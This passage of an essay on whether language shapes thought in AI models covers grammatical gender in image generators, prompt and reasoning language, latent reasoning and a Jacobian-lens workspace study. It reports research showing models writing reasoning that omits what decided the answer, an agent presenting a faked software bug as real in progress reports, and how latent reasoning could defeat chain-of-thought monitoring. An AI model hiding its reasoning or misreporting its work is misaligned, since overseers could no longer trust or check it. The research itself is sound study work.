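For feminine nouns, the share of women therefore rose by only three points compared with English, from 35% to 38%. (The paper's abstract gives the English figure as 28%, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

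The increase of 51 points for masculine nouns is probably much larger than the effect of grammar, because the generators drew mostly men for feminine nouns too. They may draw men by default in these languages and rely less on stereotypes. That alone would produce men equally often for both kinds of noun, but the generators drew men 73% of the time for masculine nouns and 62% for feminine ones. Stereotypes would predict the opposite difference, so grammar probably had some effect.

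There were also clear counter-examples. With DALL-E 3, feminine German nouns produced women in 25% of images, compared with 53% for their English translations. For Russian, the figures were 26% and 50%. With Flux, the share of women rose from 15% for the English translations to 53% for the French nouns, but for Italian it fell from 20% to 11%. Saeed and colleagues suspect that the English results for feminine nouns partly reflect developers' efforts to reduce bias in English, though they accept that their data cannot prove this. Such efforts would be another cause of differences between languages.

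Other words in the prompts also marked gender. The French prompts used *un seul* and *engagé* with masculine nouns, and *une seule* and *engagée* with feminine ones. French writers use the same forms to describe men and women, so a generator could treat them as information about whom to draw. It would then be like the people who gave a fork a man's or a woman's voice because the noun's gender was their only clue. Using these forms as clues wouldn't show that the generator has a more feminine concept of a guard.

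Saeed and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Mihaylov and Shtedritski, in which language models described bridges as "beautiful" in languages where the noun is feminine and "strong" where it is masculine. But the claim that German and Spanish speakers do this is famous, and the models' training text may well have included it, so nouns less often used to illustrate the claim would make a better test.

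### Seagulls, smiles and cultural style

Psychologists have reported that East Asians pay more attention to context and relations than North Americans do. When asked which two of a seagull, the sky and a dog belong together, East Asians more often choose the seagull and the sky, while Americans more often choose the two animals. If a prompt in Chinese brings out the habits of people who write in Chinese, a model's answers should show the same difference between Chinese and English prompts.

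Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, tested the effect of prompt language with eight tasks. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 and two models from the Chinese company Baidu, ERNIE 4.5 and iRAG-1.0, and ran each task 100 times for each combination of developer and language. Of 18 comparisons, the effect of prompt language matched the human pattern in eight, contradicted it in seven, and was absent in three where people do differ.

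Models drew more objects in a landscape when the prompt was in Chinese (10.7 compared with 8.9 in English), as the human studies predict. But when they described a picture, they mentioned more objects in English (10.9 compared with 10.1). English prompts also led models to rate both excited and calm feelings as more desirable, although Americans are thought to favour excitement and Chinese people calm. ERNIE gave calm feelings the maximum rating of 5 in all 100 runs when prompted in English. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that makes models sound like cheerful assistants, and call the overall pattern "machine culture".

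Some of the averages hide larger effects in individual models. In the seagull task, the average preference for pairing by relation was almost the same in Chinese (7.10) and English (7.04), but the language of the prompt shifted the two models in opposite directions. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, the reverse of the pattern in human studies. The averages imply that GPT-4o scored about 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English, which matches the human pattern.

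Even a perfect match between the models' answers and people's would have been evidence about the culture reflected in the training texts. Hu and colleagues don't identify any feature of Chinese grammar that would lead someone to pair a seagull with the sky. The mixed results make it unlikely that a Chinese prompt reliably gets a model to answer as a Chinese person would, but they provide little evidence about linguistic relativity.

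Differences in length may explain some of the results, since a longer description can mention more objects and feelings. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) asked five models 68 questions in English and Norwegian, and chose the language of the answer separately. Answers were longer on average when they were in the same language as the question. English questions led to answers averaging 428 words in English and 204 in Norwegian, while Norwegian questions led to 345 words in Norwegian and 268 in English. Researchers who vary only the prompt's language, and let the model answer in that language, can't separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the answer's.

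### The same maze in Icelandic

A language can also put a model at a disadvantage in a task with no cultural content. Einarsson (2025), in *MazeEval*, had eight models find their way through mazes without seeing them. At each step, a model received its coordinates, those of the exit and the distance to the nearest wall in each direction, then chose to go north, south, east or west. The mazes were identical in English and Icelandic. The largest size at which each model solved at least one of five mazes was:

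| Model | English | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 × 12 | 8 × 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 × 11 | 8 × 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 × 11 | 8 × 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8 × 8 | 7 × 7 |
| GPT-4o | 8 × 8 | 8 × 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 × 8 | 8 × 8 |
| o3 | at least 15 × 15 | at least 15 × 15 |

GPT-4o-mini solved none in either language. The advantage of English was statistically significant across all the models together, but not for any single model after Einarsson corrected for testing eight of them.

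Icelandic has ordinary words for the four directions, and the models had to choose from the same four moves in both languages, so vocabulary is unlikely to have made the mazes harder. Einarsson thinks the models did worse in Icelandic because they learn from much less Icelandic text, which is plausible but untested. OpenAI's reasoning model, o3, solved a 30 × 30 maze in both languages and failed a 40 × 40 one in both. This fits his explanation, as Icelandic itself does not seem to be an obstacle to a sufficiently capable model.

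A model that does badly in a language such as Tseltal may simply have learned from very little text in that language. Anyone expecting a Whorfian effect might mistake the gap in performance between languages for one, especially if the language tested has unusual words for space.

Tokenization can make such gaps worse. In *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) showed a model pictures of two coloured shapes and a text stating which item was in the object of each colour. They then asked what was in, say, the cone. The model was right 99.5% of the time when everything was in English, but 90% when the text was in Mandarin and the question in Arabic. Prompts entirely in Arabic took about 28% more tokens than English ones, and 12% of the Arabic prompts exceeded the model's limit and were cut short. The missing text alone could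 cause mistakes, regardless of Arabic grammar.

### Choosing the language of written reasoning

Researchers can change the language of a model's written reasoning while keeping the question and answer in English, so they don't have to translate the question.

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, made models reason in one of 15 languages by starting their reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking" in that language. They gave four models 100 open-ended questions, collected 15 answers to each, and counted how many were meaningfully different. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in English, 28.6% of its answers were distinct, or about four out of 15. The average for the other languages was 36.0%, and Hebrew reached 41.3%, or about six out of 15. When the model used a different language for each answer, 43.7% were distinct.

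Across the four models, reasoning in another language raised the share of distinct answers by 5 to 8 percentage points on average and lowered a quality score by 1 to 2 points out of 100. The gains were smaller on a second set of questions, where Qwen3-32B's share rose only from 27.0% to 27.5%.

Xu and Zhang mention the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis as one reason to expect such an effect. They also found that answers varied more when the activations during reasoning were further from those for English, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88. But this distance doesn't measure how different the grammars are. All four models gave more varied answers when they reasoned in Norwegian than in Chinese (39.7% and 29.0% for Qwen3-8B), even though Norwegian is closely related to English and Chinese is not. The amount of training data fits these results better. The models come from Chinese companies and probably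 learned from far more Chinese than Norwegian, and a model's answers may vary more in a language it was trained on less.

The language of reasoning also affected judgements about values. Xu and Zhang used multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and measured how widely the answers spread, on a scale from 0 to 100. For Qwen3-8B, the spread was 40.0 when it always reasoned in English and 59.0 when it reasoned in 15 languages. Asking for novel answers in English raised the spread to 52.7, so part of the increase doesn't require other languages. A wider spread also doesn't show that the answers reflect the values of those languages' speakers.

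Some models switch languages without being asked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek began to mix languages during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The developers added a reward for keeping to one language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent, left performance in mathematics about the same and made coding slightly worse. They accepted the decline because people find text in one language easier to read.

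This small loss in performance might suggest that mixing languages helps a model reason, perhaps because some ideas are easier to express in one language than another, or because models do better in the languages they know best. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that mixing persists in DeepSeek-R1 despite the reward, and that models answer questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese significantly better when they can reason only in Latin or Chinese script. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) finds that, during reinforcement learning, written reasoning drifts back towards the language that dominated the earlier training text. The last two findings suggest the second explanation, which doesn't require English or Chinese grammar to be especially good for reasoning.

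### Claude in twenty languages

In July 2026, news outlets reported that Claude behaves differently in different languages. Tran's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (*The Week*, 2026) suggested that users who want a friendlier tone might switch languages. The reports were based on Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, which analysed 309,815 real conversations, split about equally across three Claude models and 20 languages.

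Claude labelled the values that its own responses expressed in each conversation, using a list of 339 such as encouragement and accuracy. The researchers then reduced these to four scales, based on which values tend to occur together. The scales capture 15% of the variation. Responses differed most between languages on the scale from warmth to rigour. Those in Hindi and Arabic were the warmest, with more humour and praise, while those in English and Russian more often corrected details and asked for evidence.

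Anthropic adjusted the results for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so the differences are not just due to people asking for different things in different languages. But it did not give Claude the same requests in 20 languages, and people who write in Hindi may differ from those who write in Russian in ways the adjustments miss. The labels may also be inaccurate, since Claude might label ordinary politeness in Hindi as warmth.

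Anthropic says it doesn't know the cause, but suggests that differences in the amount and kind of training text may be responsible. Grammar is not an obvious explanation. Having to choose between more and less formal words for "you" doesn't readily explain a warmer manner in Hindi, because Russian speakers have to make a similar choice and Claude's responses in Russian were among the most rigorous.

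### An experiment that would isolate grammar

None of these studies separates grammar from the other causes, because all of them use existing models, and real languages differ in too many ways at once. A better experiment would train matched models on the same English text with one obligatory grammatical feature added. Replacing "you" with a formal and a familiar word, as proposed earlier, would do this for formality. Grammatical gender would allow a stricter test, because researchers could assign genders to nouns at random.

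Researchers could replace "a" and "the" before singular nouns with two invented articles, such as *sul* for words for women and *dap* for words for men. A coin toss would determine which article each object takes, so one model might learn from text containing *sul bridge* and *dap key*. A second model would learn from the same text with the objects' articles swapped. Plural nouns would have no article, so the researchers could ask both models about "bridges" and "keys" without marking gender.

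If the first model then described bridges as more elegant than the second did, neither the culture of the texts nor the amount of data could explain the difference, since both models learned from the same texts. Translation could not explain it either, because nobody would have translated anything. Researchers would need to train several models of each kind to allow for chance differences.

The vector for "bridge" would probably shift slightly towards "woman", because *sul* would appear next to both words. The shift would count as a change in the model's concept of a bridge only if it also affected the model's judgements about bridges, such as whether one is likely to be slender or to carry a heavy load.

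## Whether language models reason in words

When a question takes several steps to answer, a language model can write them out first, as a chain of thought, or work through them in its activations without writing them. Some activations are linked to words the model could write but doesn't, and others have no clear link to any word. A model may use all of these for a single answer, so even if it often writes its reasoning in English, that does not show that it reasons in English, or in words at all.

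### What writing adds

Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps a model can take in a row. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it needs 21 before it can get 42, and 42 before it can get 49. Attention lets the model use information from earlier positions, but each layer can use only what lower layers produced there, so attention doesn't provide extra steps. The model can get more steps by writing "21", because the written number enters at the first layer and the model can use all its layers again for the next step.

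Short calculations don't need written steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.5 correctly solved an arithmetic problem without writing any. They could read 21, 42 and 49 from its layers, in that order.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tests how often models can give the answer before their written reasoning reaches it, by cutting that reasoning short. On school mathematics problems in eleven languages, models often could, sometimes before they had written any reasoning. This was more common in larger models and in languages with plenty of training text, and much less common in Swahili. The paper concludes that written reasoning mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. That seems too strong, because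 the effect largely disappeared on harder competition problems, where models presumably need the written reasoning to find the answer.

Even when written reasoning helps, it may leave out what decided the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that supported A without mentioning the pattern. Training doesn't prevent this, because models learn to write steps that resemble people's reasoning or lead to good answers, and those steps can omit something that influenced the result.

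A model's explanation after the fact can be wrong too. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) cite earlier work by Anthropic on how Claude does addition. Claude had estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately, but it said it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school. Xie and Alanwar point out that people also explain their choices with reasons that did not cause them.

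### Reasoning without choosing a token

A model normally ends each step by choosing one token. The next step starts from that token's embedding, which contains no information about the alternatives. Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips this choice for several steps. At each of them, it feeds the last activation back in as the next input. The model then starts writing tokens again.

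Suppose a model has to find a route from a village with two roads out. A written chain of thought has to name one road first, and if that road is a dead end, the model must go back and try the other. An activation can give some weight to both roads, and the next activation can give weight to the places either road leads to. According to Xie and Alanwar, this lets Coconut explore several possibilities at once instead of committing early to one, as a written chain must.

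A 2026 review reports that reasoning in activations or images beats written reasoning on several tasks. Visual Planning, for example, plans in sequences of images and does better than text-based planning on spatial problems. But Hao and colleagues found that Coconut, which reasons in activations, did better than written reasoning only on logic problems that required a search, and was less accurate on school mathematics.

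Researchers have also let models send one another activations instead of messages. The argument for this is that activations can express more than words and lose nothing in transit. But Xie and Alanwar cite a test in which the overall effect on one benchmark combined a benefit and a harm, both of which reversed in a larger model. A better final score therefore doesn't show that the models exchanged useful thoughts.

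Coconut shows that a language model can learn to reason without choosing words, but not that ordinary models do so. The activations it feeds back may also still be linked to words. For example, an activation that gives weight to two roads might do so by pointing partly towards each road's name.

### The Jacobian lens

To find out whether a model's silent reasoning involves words, Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that make the model more likely to output a particular word, immediately or later. The logit lens decodes an activation into words as if it came from the last layer. This works poorly in earlier layers, which may represent the same word by a different direction. The Jacobian lens first translates the activation into the form the last layer uses.

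To build it, the researchers ask how the final activations would change if they changed one number in a middle-layer activation very slightly. A table of these rates of change, for every number in the middle-layer activation and every number in the final one, is called a Jacobian. A table from a single prompt would partly reflect that prompt's peculiarities, so they average over a thousand prompts:

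*J* = average of ∂**h**(last layer, position *t′*) / ∂**h**(middle layer, position *t*)

Here **h** is an activation, and the average covers every position *t* and every position *t′* from *t* onwards. Including later positions matters because a model may use a concept now and mention it only several words later. The lens then converts an activation into a probability for each token:

softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × **h**))

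*W* is the table of output vectors and "norm" is a standard rescaling step.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, the output vector is (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "ant", and the later layers swap the two numbers. A middle-layer activation of (0, 2) then becomes (2, 0). The logit lens leaves out the swap, so it gives "ant" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0. The Jacobian lens includes the swap, so it gives "spider" a score of 2 and "ant" a score of 0. Without the rescaling, the probability of "spider" is then 0.88.

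For each layer, the method also gives every token a direction, which the researchers can use to change an activation. The J-space is their name for the activations that combine a few of these directions. They argue that it works as a workspace, a small store of information that many parts of the model can use. About 25 token directions are active at once in the middle layers, and these directions never account for more than a tenth of the variation in activations.

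### Spiders, ants and Spanish

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. The researchers measured how far the activations pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", then swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else. The model then answered "6".

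In fifty questions with a hidden middle step like this, swapping the middle concept produced the answer for the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap changes the answer directly because the "spider" direction already contains some of the "8".

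The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question:

| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
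| Say whether the passage changes language (a French sentence had been added) | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" was about equally visible through the lens in every kind of task, but it affected only tasks where the model had to name the language or use it to work something out. Writing Spanish and noticing a French sentence relied on information elsewhere.

The researchers then removed the ten most active token directions at each position, across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Even with the strongest version of this removal, Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, classify the mood of a text and find answers in a passage. But its accuracy on questions with a hidden middle step fell to nearly zero, and it did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets.

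Removing the workspace reduced the model's performance on school mathematics much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This supports the idea that a chain of thought holds intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

### Does this mean that Claude thinks in words?

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the hidden words to the words some people think in but don't say aloud. The method can return only tokens, so by itself it can't show that thought is confined to words. This limits any support the comparison might give to Whorf's assumption that people think in their language.

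Gurnee and colleagues recognise this limit. A concept such as "prompt injection", a hidden instruction meant to manipulate a model, can appear only as "prompt" and "injection", and other concepts may not appear at all. Anthropic published responses from outside researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Butlin and colleagues suggest that the real workspace might have a single concept for dogs, even though the vocabulary has separate tokens for "dog", "Dog", "DOG" and the French *chien*. It might also have separate concepts for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to, though neither has its own token.

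The lens finds word-linked directions, but an intervention experiment gives better evidence that they matter. The researchers estimated a direction for each hidden concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They then split each direction into a word-linked part, which token directions could account for, and a remainder. The word-linked part was typically 10–15% of the direction's variation. Swapping it between concepts changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers also kept the word-linked part from changing in later layers, swapping the remainder worked in 6% of trials.

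So the small part of a concept linked to tokens seems to account for most of the concept's effect in these tasks. But the researchers chose token directions for their effect on the model's output, and then judged success by that output. Butlin and colleagues raise a related doubt about the claim that many parts of the model use the workspace. A method that selects directions with large effects may pick out ones that are influential for unrelated reasons and don't belong to a single system.

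Some of Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest that tokens only approximate the real workspace. In some layers, the next layer amplified certain sparse autoencoder features even more strongly than it amplified token directions. These features don't have to correspond to individual tokens, so they may be closer to the concepts the model uses.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of the human brain inspired the work, think that counting tokens exaggerates how many concepts are active. Later analyses suggested that the 25 or so directions express only a few coherent ideas. Dehaene and Naccache note that a few directions in the workspace are very active while most are not, as one would expect if a continuous system were imitating separate symbols. They connect this with their view that humans have a "quasi-symbolic language of thought". That view is closer to Fodor's than to Whorf's,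 since such symbols, like Fodor's inner code, need not belong to English or any other language.

### Grammar outside the workspace

Whorf thought that grammar influences people mainly because they rarely notice it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that it had to continue in the past tense. Claude used the right tense, but the word "past" never appeared through the lens. If they asked Claude when the events took place, "past" did appear while it read the same passage. Claude can therefore mark tense without having the word for it in its workspace, much as an English speaker can say "threw" without thinking "past tense".

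The same is true of counting characters. Claude can break lines of text at about the right width, which requires some record of each line's length. Number words did not appear in the lens while it did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. But when the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

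These tasks are routine and may not count as reasoning, but they show that a model can represent and use information without making its name available. They also make it less likely that merely having to mark a grammatical feature such as tense would shape a model's deliberate reasoning.

The lens also gives a list of words rather than a sentence. Seeing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that there may be further structure they can't detect. If Claude reasons with something like words, we don't know whether it combines them according to any language's grammar.

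### Why silent reasoning might resemble speech

A language model can act only by producing tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it may keep intermediate results in a form close to its vocabulary because they are then easy to use in writing. This is a little like thinking for speaking, except that producing text is all a text-only model does. The researchers predict that models able to produce images could develop a visual part of the workspace. If they did, that would suggest the wordlike form comes from the kind of output a model produces rather than from a general need to think in words.

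Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, offers another explanation. A model that reads "Michael Jordan" retrieves facts about him before it is clear which ones it will need. It makes sense to store "basketball" in one standard form that later layers can use to name the sport or to predict a mention of a stadium. Since one common use is to output the word "basketball", that form may come to resemble the word's output vector. The resemblance would then be a by-product of one of the concept's many uses.

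One experiment tested whether training a model to say certain things changes its silent reasoning. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They then put it in 27 situations in which an agent had faked a software bug, asking for a progress report but not for reflection. On a scale where 1 means presenting the fake bug as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for words such as "honest" and "ethical" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's.

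Training a model to say something in one situation can affect what it does in another, and activations linked to words can carry that effect. But the training added moral content, not a new word or grammatical distinction, so the result is not evidence for linguistic relativity. Nanda also thinks other theories of how models work could have predicted this result, so it adds little support for the workspace theory.

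### Repeating the work on Qwen

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Nanda says they reproduced the core claims, though some results were weaker. Swapping a word had a weak effect on which item the model said it was thinking of. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is less capable.

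In questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the middle concept, so these results don't show that Qwen went through the middle step. Qwen might represent France and Paris in similar ways, so that changing one partly changes the other. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, but still finds the evidence from Claude convincing.

Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as one meaning "what does it mean". The replication team found that this and similar tokens appeared when the model read ambiguous text, such as a single line that might come from a poem or from ordinary prose, and appeared less often when the context made the meaning clear. Nanda thinks that models without such tokens may represent the same thing in a way the lens can't find. If so, a model can have thoughts that its vocabulary doesn't let researchers read.

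The lens can also make one language seem more important than another. When Claude gave the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in its middle layers. Replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to the word for "long". The English words therefore seem to influence the answer, but Nanda notes that a word and its translation may have similar output vectors, so changing the English word could also change the Chinese one directly.

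### Sounds that become English and Chinese words

Audio models are a useful comparison because their input need not contain words. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-Omni, which takes both sound and text. They used the logit lens to read the highest-scoring word at each layer and position while the model processed a recording. The recordings and questions were in English, but 38.5% of the readable words were Chinese and 52.6% were English. No other language exceeded 4.3%.

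During one music recording, the word for "music" appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. The Chinese word had the highest score at some point in 30% of the music recordings but in only 6% of the others, so the Chinese words were not just tokens that are common everywhere.

Fan and colleagues interpret this as a concept that belongs to no language, which the logit lens shows as whichever token is closest. The mixture makes it unlikely that the model translates every sound into English and reasons about the English words. But the lens can't distinguish a neutral concept from one that is partly Chinese and partly English. The study covers only one family of models, and another might show a different mixture.

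In another test, the model was given a recording of a roar and correctly identified the animal as a lion. When it was given only its own written description of the recording, it identified the animal as a wolf. Across a thousand recordings, it was 7.6 percentage points more accurate with the sound than with its description. Its activations therefore held information that the description left out, although the researchers could identify that information only by finding a word for it.

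### Should a model keep language at its edges?

Xie and Alanwar argue that language belongs at a model's boundary, where it communicates with people, and not in its internal representations. They treat a word as an entry in a shared codebook. The word "car" is useful because the speaker and listener already know about cars, not because the word contains that knowledge. Human speech conveys about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. That rate suits human listeners, but a machine isn't limited to it and doesn't need to reason at it.

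Their main comparison is with people with aphasia, who can lose most of their language and still do arithmetic. They also cite V-JEPA 2, which learned from over a million hours of video and fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then pick up and place objects in two laboratories that were new to it, succeeding 65–80% of the time depending on the object. Skills like these do not require a language model, but moving objects is a much narrower task than answering questions about law, illness and history.

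In *Language and Thought: The View from LLMs*, Rothschild (2025) bases the opposing case on that difference in breadth. He argues that only AI systems trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects, because language leaves out so much. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A system that predicts video has to deal with every shadow and movement, whereas a sentence can state just the facts that matter for a conclusion. On this view, language makes general reasoning possible with the computing power we have.

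The same pattern could also arise because text contains a great deal of reasoning that people have already done, including arguments, explanations and solutions to problems. Video usually shows what happened without stating what follows from it. Language models might therefore reason more broadly because they learned from examples of reasoning, and not only because sentences are compact. To separate these explanations, researchers could train a model on equally compact symbols that describe events but contain no human reasoning.

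Rothschild's case is stronger as a claim about how models learn to reason than as a claim about what they reason with afterwards. A model could learn useful abstractions from text and then compute with them in activations that don't resemble sentences. That would be compatible with much of what Xie and Alanwar propose. Rothschild also leaves open how far language shapes human thought. His argument doesn't require English and Russian to have different effects, because both are far more compact than video.

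A model's reasoning would be harder for people to check if it weren't in words. In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues from many organisations called the ability to monitor chains of thought a new but fragile opportunity for safety, which latent reasoning could remove. The Jacobian lens might restore some of that ability. But Nanda warns that extensive training in latent reasoning could move a model's representations away from human words, and then the lens might stop working.
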